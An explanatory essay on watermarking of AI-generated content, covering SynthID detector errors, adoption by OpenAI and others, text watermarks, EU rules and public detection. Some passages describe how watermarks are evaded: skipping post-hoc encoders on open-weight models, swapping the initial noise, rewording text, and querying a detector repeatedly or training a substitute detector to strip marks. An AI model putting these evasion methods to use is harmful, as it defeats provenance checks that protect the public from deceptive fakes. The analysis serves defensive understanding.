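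The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes a case from January. The White House had posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted a version in which Armstrong looked composed. Reporters uploaded both versions to Gemini, along with a cropped copy of the White House picture. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or altered the White House picture and the cropped copy. The Intercept published this finding, but Google could not reproduce it. When the reporters tried again, Gemini called the White House picture an authentic photograph, without mentioning SynthID, and described the crying woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, it answered that, according to SynthID, the picture was not made with Google's AI.

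The "authentic photograph" answer was clearly a chatbot error, since Gemini gave no sign of having used the detector and misdescribed the picture. The other two answers are harder to explain. The decoder may have found a mark that was not there or later missed a real one, or Gemini may have misreported a correct result. The Intercept could not determine which, because the public could not then easily query the decoder except through Gemini, and Google did not explain the discrepancy.

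Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories later traced a different set of wrong answers to the Gemini chatbot. In *Warning*, he describes uploading real and AI-generated files one after another in four separate chats. Each time, Gemini repeated its result for the first file when he asked about the next one, so a real video uploaded after a fake one appeared to carry a watermark, and a fake uploaded after a real one appeared to have none. His colleagues got the same results with other files. On 16 July 2026 Google told Lead Stories that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this. The fault does not obviously explain The Intercept's case, where Gemini's first reply gave different results for files in the same chat.

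A detector that works without a chatbot should avoid such mix-ups, and Google opened one to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (2026). But the detector can still be wrong. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool after the investigation. The decoder may have raised false alarms, or someone may have retouched a real photograph with an AI feature without the politician knowing. In the second case, the watermark would have been correct, but the label could still have misled people because "made or edited" covers both an invented scene and a retouched photograph.

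## How much AI content carries a watermark, and who can check it?

By October 2026 Google had put SynthID on more than 180 billion images and videos and on 240,000 years of audio, according to company figures in Constantin's *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026). A year earlier, the SynthID-Image paper had reported more than ten billion images and video frames. The eighteenfold difference is not an accurate measure of growth, because the paper counted video frames and the 2026 figure counted whole videos. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second counts as one video or 240 frames, so the 2026 total would have been higher if it had counted frames. The paper's figure also seems to have been old when it appeared, because Google's *SynthID Detector* had given the same round number in May 2025, for "pieces of content".

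A fairer comparison is with 19 May 2026, when Google's totals were over 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Over the next four and a half months, the image and video total rose by about 80% and the audio total quadrupled.

That works out at more than 500 million newly marked images and videos a day. Google's checks in Search, the Gemini app and Chrome handle just over a million requests a day, or roughly one for every 500 new marks. Gowal and colleagues had expected checks to outnumber new marks, mainly because of automatic scanning. Google's figure would not include such scanning, but it suggests that few people check a picture on their own initiative.

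None of these totals can be converted into a share of all AI-generated content, because no available count includes everything other companies' models produce and the pictures people make on their own computers. The nearest substitute is a survey of 50 widely used image generators. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%), while only 8% had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. A revision in October 2025 kept the watermarking figure but raised the labelling figure to 18%. A journal version, *Missing the Mark*, followed in 2026.

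The 38% is a share of systems, so a small app counts as much as a generator with hundreds of millions of users. The share of AI images that carry a mark could be much higher if the biggest services add one. The survey also predates August 2026, when the EU duty began to apply, so it shows what companies did when marking was voluntary, not whether they now comply. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that companies had conflicting incentives. Many customers want pictures with no sign of AI, but companies that train large models have a reason to mark their output, since models can get worse when they learn from AI-generated material.

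### Other companies adopt SynthID

OpenAI's decision to use SynthID was the biggest change in 2026. Gowal and colleagues had noted in their paper that OpenAI had announced an invisible watermark for images and audio but had not released one. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It added SynthID to supported audio on 31 July. OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024, and it added the watermark as a backup.

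This supports the case Gowal and his colleagues made for adding a watermark after an image is generated, because a direct competitor could adopt the system without redesigning its image model.

Nvidia had signed up earlier. In a post that the Chinese-language site traeai reproduces, Google DeepMind named two further partners, the voice-generator company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Apple has also agreed to join. But when Google opened its detector to the public in October, it covered only Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Google said support for Apple was coming "soon", and ElevenLabs was not on the list. Until ElevenLabs is added, someone who receives a suspicious voice message made with its software may get no answer from the detector.

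Some large companies remain outside the group. Meta has its own checker for pictures from its Muse Image models, but Constantin reports that Reuters found in July that it missed cropped versions of Meta's own fakes. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had used an open-source watermarking library in some of their models by the time of the 2025 survey. Someone checking an unfamiliar picture may therefore still have to try several tools, a problem the Code's February 2027 interoperability deadline is meant to solve.

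### Marks in text

Anthropic and OpenAI also began to watermark text in 2026, and both gave the EU AI Act as the reason. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own secret key, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI uses a method called textGrain, which it says "matched or exceeded" other approaches, including SynthID-Text, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

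The companies apply the same law differently. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. OpenAI started with eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU and lets API customers anywhere opt in, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026). An essay that a student in Brazil writes with Claude can therefore carry a mark, while one written with ChatGPT probably doesn't.

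Even where a text watermark is present, it is weaker than an image watermark. OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). The Code requires a watermark only in text longer than 200 tokens, and at that length the detector would miss about one passage in five even without editing.

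A text mark also cannot establish who wrote a text, because it can only be in words that the model chose. If Claude translates a novel that a person wrote, the whole translation carries the mark because Claude picked every word. Correcting the punctuation in a student's essay may leave too few changes to detect. Anthropic says that a mark shows Claude was probably involved but cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing. Code usually carries less of a mark than prose because replacing one term with another often breaks a program.

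According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company had added marks to most of its current models by November, though four older ones had only some types of mark. On another older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text mark can fail if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model departs from the most likely next word. This is a small problem for Anthropic, which can fix its own software, but with an open-weight model the user controls all of these settings.

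### The gap left by open-weight models

Companies that host their models can add a watermark to every output. But InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* points out that people who run open-weight models on their own machines control how the output is produced. They can therefore leave the watermark out.

Avoiding a post-hoc watermark like SynthID-Image takes no skill for people who run the image generator on their own computers. A separate encoder adds the mark after the picture is generated, so a user who never runs the encoder gets the same picture without a mark. Gowal and colleagues count this independence from the model among the method's advantages, partly because it makes the watermark easy to "simply turn on or off". That is convenient for Google, which wants every picture marked and controls the switch, but it also lets people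 who run the generator themselves leave the watermark off.

Users can also avoid many built-in marks. If the mark comes from a pattern in the random noise at the start of generation, the user can supply ordinary noise instead. A mark is harder to avoid if the developer trains it into the model's weights, as in Stable Signature, a method that Gowal and colleagues discuss. Every picture then carries the mark, though a skilled user might be able to remove it by retraining the model. This method also ties the watermark to a particular model, which Google wanted to avoid.

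The SynthID-Image paper also discusses an "open models" setting, in which the watermarking networks themselves are published. If Google released the decoder, removing the mark would become so easy that forgery would be the more important threat to defend against. Releasing the encoder would help developers of open-weight image models who want to use SynthID, but it would not stop their users from turning it off.

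EU law closes only part of the gap. Article 50 applies to AI systems, such as an app or a website. Rijsbosch and colleagues explain that providers of open-source systems are not exempt, and the European Commission's guidelines also apply the article to these systems. A company that offers an image website built on an open-weight model must therefore mark the pictures, even if another company trained the model. A developer who publishes only the model has no such duty, though the EU encourages developers to build marking into the model. Ordinary end users have no duties under the article, so someone who downloads a model and makes a fake at home may produce an unmarked picture without anyone breaking the marking rule.

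Gowal and colleagues write that SynthID has to become part of a set of tools, including C2PA, that "all major players" in industry and government adopt, and that people must be able to see the information these tools produce. This will take cooperation and policy as well as better technology. They list stronger security for open models as future work.

Their reply is convincing for hosted services, and the partnerships of 2026 are a step in that direction. It is much less convincing for open-weight models, because a person with a downloaded model is not a major player and has no need to cooperate. The more promising part of the reply is C2PA, which camera makers can use to sign real photographs. A news photographer could then show where a picture came from, even if nobody can prove that an unmarked fake is artificial. This would help only where the metadata survives, and most old photographs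 and many new ones have no signature.

### What a missing mark means

Incomplete coverage makes a negative result hard to interpret. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all images are AI-made, that 60% of those receive a watermark, and that 99% of the watermarks remain detectable. In a sample of 1,000 images, 297 of the 500 AI-made images would show a detectable mark and 203 would not. If we ignore false alarms, the other 500 images would show no mark either, so 203 of the 703 images without a detectable mark, or about 29%, would be AI-made.

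In general, if $a$ is the share of images that are AI-made and $m$ is the share of those with a detectable mark, the chance that an unmarked image is AI-made is

$$\frac{a(1-m)}{a(1-m)+(1-a)}$$

In this example, finding no watermark lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 50% to 29%. If every watermark survived editing, the chance would fall only slightly further, to 28.6%. If companies marked 90% of AI-made images, with the same 99% survival rate, it would fall to about 10%. On these assumptions, getting more generators to add a watermark matters far more than improving one that already survives nearly all ordinary editing.

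The calculation also assumes that the picture was chosen at random. Someone planning a hoax can choose a generator that adds no mark, so the chance that an unmarked picture is fake is higher than the calculated 29% if the picture already looks suspicious.

OpenAI and Google word their results with some care. OpenAI draws no definite conclusion when its checker finds neither a watermark nor metadata. Google's detector returns "Watermark not detected", and according to its FAQ, the file may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. Google uses this result whenever the detector finds no confident signal, so an uncertain score seems to get the same label as a picture with no trace of a watermark. Gowal and colleagues, however, had described a system that could return no verdict in unclear cases. A separate "uncertain" result would give users more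 information, particularly about heavily edited pictures.

### Public checking and its risks

When Gowal and his colleagues published their paper in October 2025, only trusted testers could use the verification service it described. The website that Kohli announced a year later is free and accepts images, video and audio, but users need a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google, when asked, confirmed there is no other way to get access. The site has daily limits, and its terms forbid using software to check files in bulk. According to Rijo, Google deletes each uploaded file after returning the result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours.

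The restrictions are inconvenient, but they make the watermark harder to attack. Anyone who can query a detector has black-box access, meaning they can see its answers but not how it works. With unlimited queries, an attacker could make a small change to a marked picture, upload it, and repeat until the detector stopped finding the mark. They could also use many answers to train a substitute detector and look for changes that fool it, since those changes often fool the original too. Both attacks take more time and effort if each person gets only a few queries, so Gowal and colleagues list query limits among their defences.

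The 2025 version of Google's detector highlighted the parts of an image most likely to carry the watermark. The public version reports only whether it found one, which gives an attacker less information, whether or not that was Google's reason for the change. For video and audio, the detector still shows which segments are marked.

These limits also prevent some of the most useful kinds of checking. A news agency can't run its archive through the public site, and a social network can't scan its users' posts with it. The Code gives journalists, regulators and researchers unlimited free use, so Google needs to offer them another way to check content. OpenAI already lets developers build its checks into their own software. That makes the watermark more useful, but the security of OpenAI's marks then depends partly on how strictly the company limits developers' queries.

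Access to text detectors is much narrower. Google's first detector portal accepted text, but the public version supports only image, video and audio file formats. Anthropic offers text detection as a private preview to eligible bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI is starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Because each company has its own key, a fact-checker with an anonymous article would also have to ask each one separately to check it.

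A watermark that anyone could verify but only the provider could create would remove much of this conflict. The provider would hide a digital signature, like the one in a C2PA manifest, in the content itself. Gowal and his colleagues want to work toward such a watermark but expect it to need a larger payload. Ed25519, a common type of signature, takes 512 bits, nearly four times as many as SynthID-O carries.

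Robustness is another obstacle. Fairoze and colleagues built one scheme that is publicly checkable and provably unforgeable, but it has limited robustness. The weak point of their more robust design is still the networks that compare images. Networks that performed better also tended to resist attack somewhat better, so future ones may be good enough. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026) still described the more robust design as impractical without such an improvement. It also lists newer proposals for text, including one that steers the model towards both a public and a private set of words. This could let anyone look for part of the signal while the provider keeps the rest secret.
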